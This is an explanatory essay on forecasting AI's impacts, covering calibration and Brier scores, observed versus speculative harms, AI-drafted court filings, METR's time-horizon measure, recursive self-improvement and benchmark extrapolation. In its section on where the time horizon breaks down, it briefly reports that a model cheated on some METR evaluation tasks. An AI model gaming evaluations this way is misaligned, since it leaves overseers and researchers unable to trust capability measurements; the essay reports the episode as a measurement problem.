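# Forecasting the Impacts of Rapidly Advancing AI and Weighing Speculative Against Observed Harms

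## What does it mean to be calibrated about harms from AI?

Forecasting the impacts of artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how increasingly capable AI systems will affect jobs, courts, public safety and the rest of social life. Economists, professional forecasters, AI developers and government advisers all attempt it. They now focus mostly on general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject.

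The evidence on harms from AI is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, finds robust empirical evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but has to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis for others. Anyone deciding how worried to be therefore has to weigh observed harms against predicted ones.

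In statistics, calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A person who is calibrated about harms from AI worries about each one as much as the evidence warrants. That requires being clear about what a prediction covers, because a forecaster can be right about the technology and wrong about its effects.

### From capability to impact

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Adoption is how widely and deeply people and organisations use a capability. Impact is the change in the world, good or bad, that would not have happened without the AI system. Capability can lead to adoption, and adoption to impact, but either step can fail to happen.

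In 2022, a tenant whose landlord refused to return a deposit could pay a lawyer, write an amateur letter or give up. An observer then might have made three forecasts: that AI would soon be able to draft a competent legal letter, that people without lawyers would use it to do so, and that ordinary people would then settle their disputes faster and more cheaply.

The forecast about capability came true within months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored about 297 on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, the test most US states use to license lawyers. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) notes that this is a passing score in every jurisdiction. In slides for a World Bank conference, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cautions that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

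The forecast about adoption has held up too. Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. For two decades, people represented themselves in about 11% of these cases, but the share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. It rose in areas where the main task is to write a well-organised account of the facts, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and barely changed in patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The share flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) gives a higher figure for state courts, with signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California. These detection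 figures are uncertain. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings.

The forecast about impact has fared worse. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases were not ending any sooner, and that by mid-2025 the volume of docket entries (motions, responses, orders and the like) that these cases generated in their first 180 days was 158% above its pre-AI average. According to *The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate analysis of federal filings, courts dismissed 61.1% of the self-represented complaints that showed signs of AI drafting, against 53.6% of the rest, and the AI-flagged complaints won no more often. This doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse, because first-time filers wrote more of the flagged ones and might have done badly anyway. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice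 in the Age of AI* makes a similar objection to Shah and Levy, that they describe the new filings as a burden on the courts without showing that AI use led to weaker cases.

Cheaper legal drafting may not make justice cheaper. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as letters and motions, from the outcomes clients want. When a tenant writes a letter to recover a deposit, the letter is the output and the returned deposit is the outcome, which depends partly on what the landlord does. If the landlord also has a chatbot and quickly sends back a polished refusal, both sides produce more documents for the same result. Two other bottlenecks apply even if the landlord has no chatbot. Laws against practising law without a licence may deter companies from offering legal help through AI, and a human judge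 still has to read what the parties send.

Curl and colleagues cite the digitisation of documents as a precedent. Searchable files could have made it cheaper for litigants to exchange evidence before trial, but lawyers used the growing number of documents to impose costs on each other. Large companies reported that their average costs in major litigation rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence is too limited to show what digitisation itself caused. They also limit their claim to what happens by default. Reforms could change the result, and some legal work, such as estate planning, involves no opponent.

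Impact is the hardest link to measure because it requires estimating what would have happened without AI. Everyone with an internet connection gained access to the same chatbots at once, so Shah and Levy had no unexposed group for comparison and could only use earlier years. They therefore claim no causal effect, though they find the jump difficult to explain without AI. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) supports their caution, since only some of the surges in its data on 12 government services began around ChatGPT's release in late 2022. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* (November 2026) reports that British public servants blame chatbots for the longer and more numerous complaints they now receive. They may well be right, but their testimony cannot establish how many complaints would have come anyway.

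The same gaps appear outside the law. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, even when a system performs a task well, what happens to jobs depends on costs, data, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance and how firms redesign their teams. Researchers also disagree about how long adoption takes, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes both positions. Some think diffusion is already fast by historical standards, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and that more capable systems may solve their own deployment problems. Others think regulation, liability and the slow work of reorganising firms will hold adoption back however good the systems become.

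### Observed and speculative harm

An observed harm is one that has occurred and been documented, with AI identified as a cause or contributor. A speculative harm is one that has not yet occurred but that people predict from argument, trends or laboratory tests. The word "speculative" is not meant as a criticism here.

Speculative and observed harms are the ends of a range. The strain on the courts falls between them, because the extra filings and docket entries are on record and AI probably contributed to them, though this hasn't been proven. Laboratory demonstrations and near misses also fall in between, and researchers use finer categories than these two to grade such evidence.

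A harm's place on this range depends on the quality of the evidence, not on the harm's size. Safety engineers usually define risk by the probability of a harm and its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to AI. The paper also describes Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's 1981 scheme, which broke risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Quality of evidence is a further measure, of how far anyone should trust the estimates of probability and severity.

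A harm can be well documented and still be small. For example, chatbots sometimes invent legal precedents, which people then cite in court. Judges put their complaints on the record and a public database collects them, but the damage in a typical case may be a rejected filing and an embarrassed lawyer. Harms that nobody has observed yet can also be both likely and large. A town built last year on a flood plain has no history of flooding, but that is no reason to think it is safe.

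A clean record may be weak evidence that a risk is small. Suppose one harm costs $1 million every year, and another has a 5% chance each year of costing $1 billion. The rare harm costs $50 million a year on average, fifty times as much as the regular one, yet there is about a 60% chance that it won't happen at all in ten years. Many speculative harms are improbable or minor, and some will never happen. For others, the likelihood is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such an attack would clearly be severe, but its likelihood and how much a model would contribute to it are much less clear.

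### Scoring a probability

A useful forecast gives a probability for something people can later check, such as "People representing themselves will account for more than 15% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025." "AI will disrupt the courts" is too vague to check. A forecaster is calibrated if, over many such forecasts, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

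The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, and seven occur. Each of the seven contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each of the three misses contributes (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The Brier score is therefore (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

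That forecaster was perfectly calibrated but gave no information about which events would happen, because 70% was the base rate, the share of such events that occur. Suppose a second forecaster considers 100 events with the same base rate and can partly tell them apart. She gives 90% to fifty of them, of which 45 occur, and 50% to the other fifty, of which 25 occur. She is also calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.17, while giving the base rate every time would again score 0.21. The improvement comes entirely from separating the more likely events from the less likely ones, which is the part of a forecast that people can act on.

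The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is a penalty for misstating the probability and is zero only when p equals q. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes confident misses more heavily. When an event fails to occur, a forecaster who gave it 99% scores 4.6 and one who gave it 70% scores 1.2, while their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.49.

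Calibration cannot be judged from a single event. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, and one outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. A single outcome is still some evidence, since an event that occurs favours a person who said 90% over a person who said 30% by three to one, but it does not show which of them had the right probability. Even ten events are a small sample. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance will see exactly seven occur only about 27% of the time, which is one reason to read the mixed records of AI forecasters with care.

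### Marginal risk

A forecast of harm also needs a baseline. If a chatbot explains how to pick a lock, and a web search brings up the same instructions, the chatbot has added little to the risk of burglary. Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools allow. Like impact, it is defined by comparison with what would happen without AI.

The idea became prominent in arguments over open models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for assessing how much such models add to the risk of misuse. They found that research at the time was insufficient to show how much open models added to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They attributed part of the disagreement to earlier studies examining different parts of the problem under different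 assumptions. The gap they found in the 2024 evidence supports neither a high estimate of the added risk nor a low one.

The choice of baseline can make a growing risk look small. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope if developers compare each new model with the models already available, some of which lack adequate safeguards. If each of ten successive releases raises a risk by 5%, the risk grows by 63%, but comparing each release with the previous one would never show an increase of more than 5%. A fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with a search engine and no AI, avoids this problem.

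### Alarmism and complacency

Alarmism is expressing more concern about a harm, more certainty about it, or an earlier date for it than the evidence supports. Complacency is expressing less concern than the evidence supports, often because nobody has seen the harm yet. The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. If the evidence supports a 30% chance of some harm, a person who says 50% and a person who says 10% each worsen their expected score by 0.04. The consequences of the two mistakes may still be very different, since one can lead people to prepare for a harm that never comes and the other can lead them to ignore a harm that does. That difference matters for deciding what to do, but it is no reason to misreport the probability.

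The same evidence can lead to both errors. An alarmist would cite the detector setting that flagged 98% of the Santa Clara complaints and conclude that AI now writes the county's lawsuits. A complacent reader would cite the 10% figure and add that nobody has proved any harm. The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors against filings in which AI had left invented citations, so their estimate of more than a third deserves more weight than either extreme. One person can also make both errors, predicting from exam scores that AI will soon replace lawyers while ignoring the judges who must read the extra filings.

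A calibrated person can be very worried. If someone has good grounds for giving a 10% chance to an event that would kill a million people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths, and fear is reasonable even though the event probably won't happen. Given that evidence, it is alarmist to call the event inevitable, even calmly, and complacent to dismiss it as science fiction.

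## Why are the effects of a fast-moving technology hard to predict?

Forecasters usually need to observe similar events many times to estimate a probability well, which a new technology does not allow. Unlike rainfall forecasters, they must also deal with people responding to their forecasts, and the evidence that would settle an argument often arrives after the decisions that depended on it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

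The problem of late evidence is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge. In *The social control of technology* (1980), he argued that while a technology is young and easy to change, people do not know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

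*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the effects of a young technology are hard to predict because its form is still changing. Its effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it at scale and organize economic activity around it. This also makes the technology harder to change, because other things come to depend on it.

Leaded petrol became hard to replace before its long-term harms were well understood. Engineers at General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Some public health scientists objected, and several workers who made the compound died of lead poisoning, but nobody had measured how years of breathing the exhaust affected children in cities. A committee convened by the US Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban.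 The evidence of harm was much stronger by the 1970s, but by then carmakers had designed engines around high-octane fuel and refiners had built plants to supply it. The United States took more than twenty years to phase out leaded petrol for road vehicles. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

The critics of the 1920s identified the right harm but lacked the data to prove it, so people can sometimes know something about a technology's effects early on. Collingridge had little hope for better prediction and looked instead for policies that would keep technologies easy to change.

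### Slow diffusion

The timing of electric motors' effects was hard to predict. Factories could buy motors in the 1880s, yet in 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. US manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) traces much of that surge to electricity, about forty years after the motors became available.

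A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how owners replaced this system in three stages. First they replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. Later they divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. Finally they removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor.

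The energy savings were slight. Most of the gain came from redesigning the factory, which no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. Owners could build on a single storey with lighter walls, place machines in the order in which materials passed between them, and alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

Few owners did any of this before the 1920s, because scrapping their serviceable factories would have lost money. Electricity from central power stations also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914, partly because utilities had by then largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build regional networks. David and Wright still reject a purely technological explanation. The First World War and the laws that followed it ended mass immigration from Europe, industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to other prices, and employers reorganised work around a smaller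 and steadier labour force.

A forecaster in 1900 who knew exactly how good electric motors would become would still have needed to foresee utility regulation, a world war and US immigration law to predict when manufacturing productivity would surge. Someone who looked only at productivity statistics in 1910 might have wrongly concluded, from accurate data, that electricity did not matter much to manufacturing.

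### Compounding growth

Some measures of AI capability have grown exponentially, which makes forecasts sensitive to the estimated doubling time. If a quantity doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). Over two years, a doubling time of four months means six doublings and 64-fold growth, while a doubling time of seven months means about 3.4 doublings and roughly 11-fold growth. Two forecasters who use these doubling times differ by only three months, but their forecasts differ by a factor of about six after two years and about 35 after four.

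AI forecasters have had to choose between different rates of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of this horizon on METR's tasks at about 210 days (seven months) historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (four and a half months) in 2025.

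Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that soon looked too low. In January 2026, the best measured system succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person around five hours. The long-run trend implied that this task length would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the trend had sped up and raised her central forecast to 24 hours. By early March, METR had measured a newer model at about 12 hours, so one more doubling would reach her forecast, with almost ten months left in the year.

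Some of that jump may be measurement error, since METR's 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time is less uncertain than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even a 10% error in the doubling time compounds. If the true doubling time is 4.4 months and a forecaster uses 4 months, the forecast will be about 46% too high after two years and more than double the true value after four years. Reanalysing past data also cannot show whether the trend will continue.

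### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A warning about a technology can lead people to prevent the harm, which then makes the warning look mistaken.

The Year 2000 computer problem is the standard example. Many older programs stored years as two digits and so could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. During the 1990s, programmers warned that payrolls, power stations and air traffic control might fail when the date changed. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the affected code. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated the danger.

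The Y2K bug was real. At a hospital in Sheffield, England, a computer that mishandled the date miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. People still dispute how much of the spending on repairs was necessary. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries and small organisations that had done little to prepare also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs answer that many of these places depended less on computers, or ran software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. Because repaired software was used across borders, comparing countries can't settle the question. Nobody knows how bad the failures would have been without the repairs, so the small number that occurred is weak evidence for either side.

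A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by making a conditional forecast, which gives a probability on the assumption that something else happens first. For example, "If nobody repairs this billing system, there is a 90% chance that it will fail" remains a reasonable forecast after someone repairs the system, but nobody can score it because its condition was not met.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Investors who believe AI will advance quickly pay for the chips that help it do so. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls an explosion in machine intelligence one of the promises of the AI boom. Bengio and colleagues describe AI developers as betting that computing power will remain important, and the developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A loss of confidence could slow progress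 by reducing this spending.

### Effects nobody has listed

Forecasters can assign a probability only to an event they have thought of. Around 1930, manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because the alternatives, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, poisoned people when they leaked. A careful assessor at the time would have checked whether the new gases were toxic or flammable, and they did well on both counts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that the gases were drifting up to the stratosphere and releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The assessor of 1930 would have left ozone depletion out of the forecast entirely, rather than underestimating its probability, because the possibility would not have occurred to him.

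Collingridge argued that decisions made under "ignorance" should be easy to reverse. A forecaster can still estimate the chance that current lists of AI's effects omit something important, and past experience suggests it is high. Such an estimate might justify keeping some money and staff in reserve, but nobody can use it to choose a particular safeguard. The missing effects may also be benefits, so counting every unknown as a danger would be alarmist.

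### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think slow diffusion will shape AI's effects as it shaped electricity's. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they reject treating AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

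Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a laboratory result must go through several steps before it changes society. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, describes the sequence: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms choose to use the products, and organisations, laws and norms then change to suit them. Each step takes time and depends partly on experience from the others, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to unfold over decades, however fast researchers invent new methods.

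*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so individuals, firms and governments have many chances to shape them, and the speed of capability growth matters less than it seems to. The guide applies this argument even to AI that improves itself.

Their recent statements give more weight to progress in capabilities but make the same central claim. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They add that the analysis should not stop there, because regulators might find ways to make trials faster. In a July keynote,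 *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". This is a large exception, because many of the essay's critics expect a discontinuity.

### Does AI need as much reorganisation as electricity?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which may be right but has no bearing on whether the essay is correct. A more substantial objection is that electricity is the wrong precedent. Factory owners had to put up new buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, whereas office workers can open a chatbot on the computers they already have. Developers can also improve the product overnight for every user at once. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might do some of the reorganising, such as by writing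 the software that connects a company's old databases.

Adoption figures support part of this objection. Bengio and colleagues reported that by February 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than 10% did. Anyone who concluded from the essay that few people would use AI for decades was wrong.

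A count of weekly users measures how widely a technology has spread, though, and the effect of electric motors depended on how much factories changed to use them. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its procedures is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts. Measured effects on jobs and output are a better test of whether firms have made deeper changes. Medicine and the courts also have bottlenecks that no software update can remove, such as the time it takes to see whether a drug harms patients or the time a judge needs to read a motion.

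The lag is therefore likely to differ between fields. It should be short in programming, where a computer can often check the result and the user can put it to work the same day. It may also be short for some harms, because the institutions that slow AI's benefits may do little to slow its misuse. A hospital needs approval, training and insurance before it relies on a new system, but a fraudster who wants to imitate someone's voice needs none of these.

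### Can AI speed up its own development?

The lag could be shortest in AI research, because the companies that build the systems are also among their heaviest users. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. If it happened inside a company, capabilities could increase greatly before the rest of society had adjusted to the previous generation of systems.

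METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside examination of whether AI has started to speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing records and surveys at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. Taken at face value, these figures imply that without that help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

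The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the work and was about to sell shares to the public. The company had a commercial interest in appearing to advance quickly, which is a reason for caution but does not show that the result is wrong.

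Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. Salvaggio reports that the company said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of its merged code, but writing code is only part of research.

Results on open-ended work are much weaker. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The papers' own authors then graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both attempts. Two papers are a very small sample, and Kapoor and colleagues, who present this as their first result, have a thesis that it supports.

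METR, which isn't arguing for that thesis, found a similar gap. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covered several tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

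Commentators who accept much of this evidence still disagree about what it implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, agrees that AI is making research much easier and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but does not think it will lead to a sudden takeoff. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but concedes that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive.

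Much of the disagreement is about the part of research that AI cannot yet do. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Research would then go 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6, times faster, and it could never go more than five times faster, even if the 80% took no time at all. If AI learned to do the remaining 20%, that limit would no longer apply. A twofold acceleration like the one METR estimated is consistent with either outcome. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests with newer models. If those models produced a series of accepted papers, that would be stronger evidence of a coming discontinuity than a further rise in the share of code that AI writes.

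## How are forecasts about AI made?

People turn evidence like METR's into forecasts by extending a trend, counting what happened in similar cases, asking a panel of experts, or writing out a possible future in detail. Most published forecasts about AI mix two or more of these methods. AI systems now make forecasts too, and in 2026 the best roughly matched skilled human forecasters on short-term questions.

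### METR's time horizon

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, considers METR's time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers had noticed that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps, so they measured how long a task an agent could finish.

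METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program that marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR assigned a length to each of the 228 tasks in the version they studied. METR paid professionals to make timed attempts at a task, typically about four, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as its length. A task with one success in an hour and another in four hours would count as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

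METR then has an AI system attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in minutes, α reflects the system's ability, and β is how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose an imaginary system has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = 4.2/0.6 = 7 and t = 128 minutes. When p is 80%, the left side is about 1.39 and t is about 26 minutes. The same system therefore has a time horizon of either about two hours or less than half an hour, depending on how reliable its user needs it to be.

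To make a forecast, people plot each system's horizon against its release date and extend the line. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days over its whole measurement period. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November the best systems could finish tasks about a work week long, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach about 145 hours after another year at the slower rate and about 400 at the faster one. A forecast is more honest when it gives a range, as Cotra did when she forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

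METR uses an exponential curve for the horizon's growth because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, not because the method requires one.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the system may not work alone for anywhere near two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares METR's human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who lacks background on the project, so a system with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do whatever a professional does in two hours. The even odds of success at the horizon are an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks vary. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded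 on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where the time horizon breaks down

METR has had trouble measuring long tasks. In the task set it used before November 2026, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates. The human times are also biased because METR leaves out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

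Cheating can make estimates of a model's time horizon very unreliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it dropped them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

Equal steps on METR's chart may also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found little difference between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. They warn that among longer tasks, difficulty could level off again or rise steeply, and METR's usual curve would not show it.

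The largest doubt is whether METR's time horizons apply to real work, which is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a different index of capability.

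A constant gap would matter less than it appears. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and forecasts of impact based on METR's chart will become less and less accurate.

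### Benchmark scores and the choice of scale

Forecasters also extrapolate scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. FrontierMath, for example, consists of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. According to Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, the best score rose from 2.0% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. A forecaster could have used those two figures to predict the score at the end of September 2026.

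A straight line gains 38.7 percentage points a year and reaches about 70%, but it would pass 100% in the middle of 2027, which is impossible. One way to avoid this is to extend the trend in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is now the score. Log-odds have no upper limit, and a constant rise in them produces an S-shaped curve that flattens as the score nears 100%. A score of 2% has log-odds of −3.89 and a score of 40.7% has −0.38, so the yearly rise was 3.52. Another nine months at that rate adds 2.64, which brings the log-odds to 2.26, or a score of about 91%.

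The starting point matters as much as the scale. Counting the o3 model, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, raises that year's best score from 2% to 24% and reduces the 2025 rise in log-odds to 0.78.

| Score at the end of 2024 | Scale | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Log-odds | 91% |
| 2% | Percentage points | 70% |
| 24% (counting o3) | Log-odds | 55% |
| 24% (counting o3) | Percentage points | 53% |

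According to the writer Benjamin Todd, models had scored 94% by September. His figure may cover different problems, because Epoch AI reports results for FrontierMath's hardest tier separately. Todd compared the 94% with his own earlier forecast of 32% for the end of 2026, which is lower than what models had already scored in 2025. Either he made that forecast long before, or both of his figures refer to the hardest tier. If they refer to the hardest tier, the score on the easier problems was probably at least as high, and the 91% forecast would still be the closest.

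One success does not show that log-odds is the correct scale, and a forecaster in January 2026 could have defended any row of the table. Starting from 24% even looks more careful, since it uses the newest result. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, which would mean no scale is right in general. The best a forecaster can do is try several scales and treat the spread between the forecasts as part of the uncertainty.

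Old data can cause the same problem. In a 2025 forecasting survey that Epoch AI analysed, the organisers told participants that three AI companies had combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the total at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. A participant who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the old figure and $19.2 billion from the newer one.

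A trend in one field may also be weak evidence about another. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and AI companies can easily train on the results. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without checkable answers.

### Reference classes and base rates

Forecasters can also set aside the details of a case and look at how often similar things have happened. They call the similar cases a reference class and this frequency the base rate.

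In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics. By mid-2026 mathematicians had solved one, a base rate of about 4% a year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. OpenAI published a solution in September. The base rate was a poor guide, whether or not these forecasters started from it, because it came from 26 years in which people worked without such AI systems.

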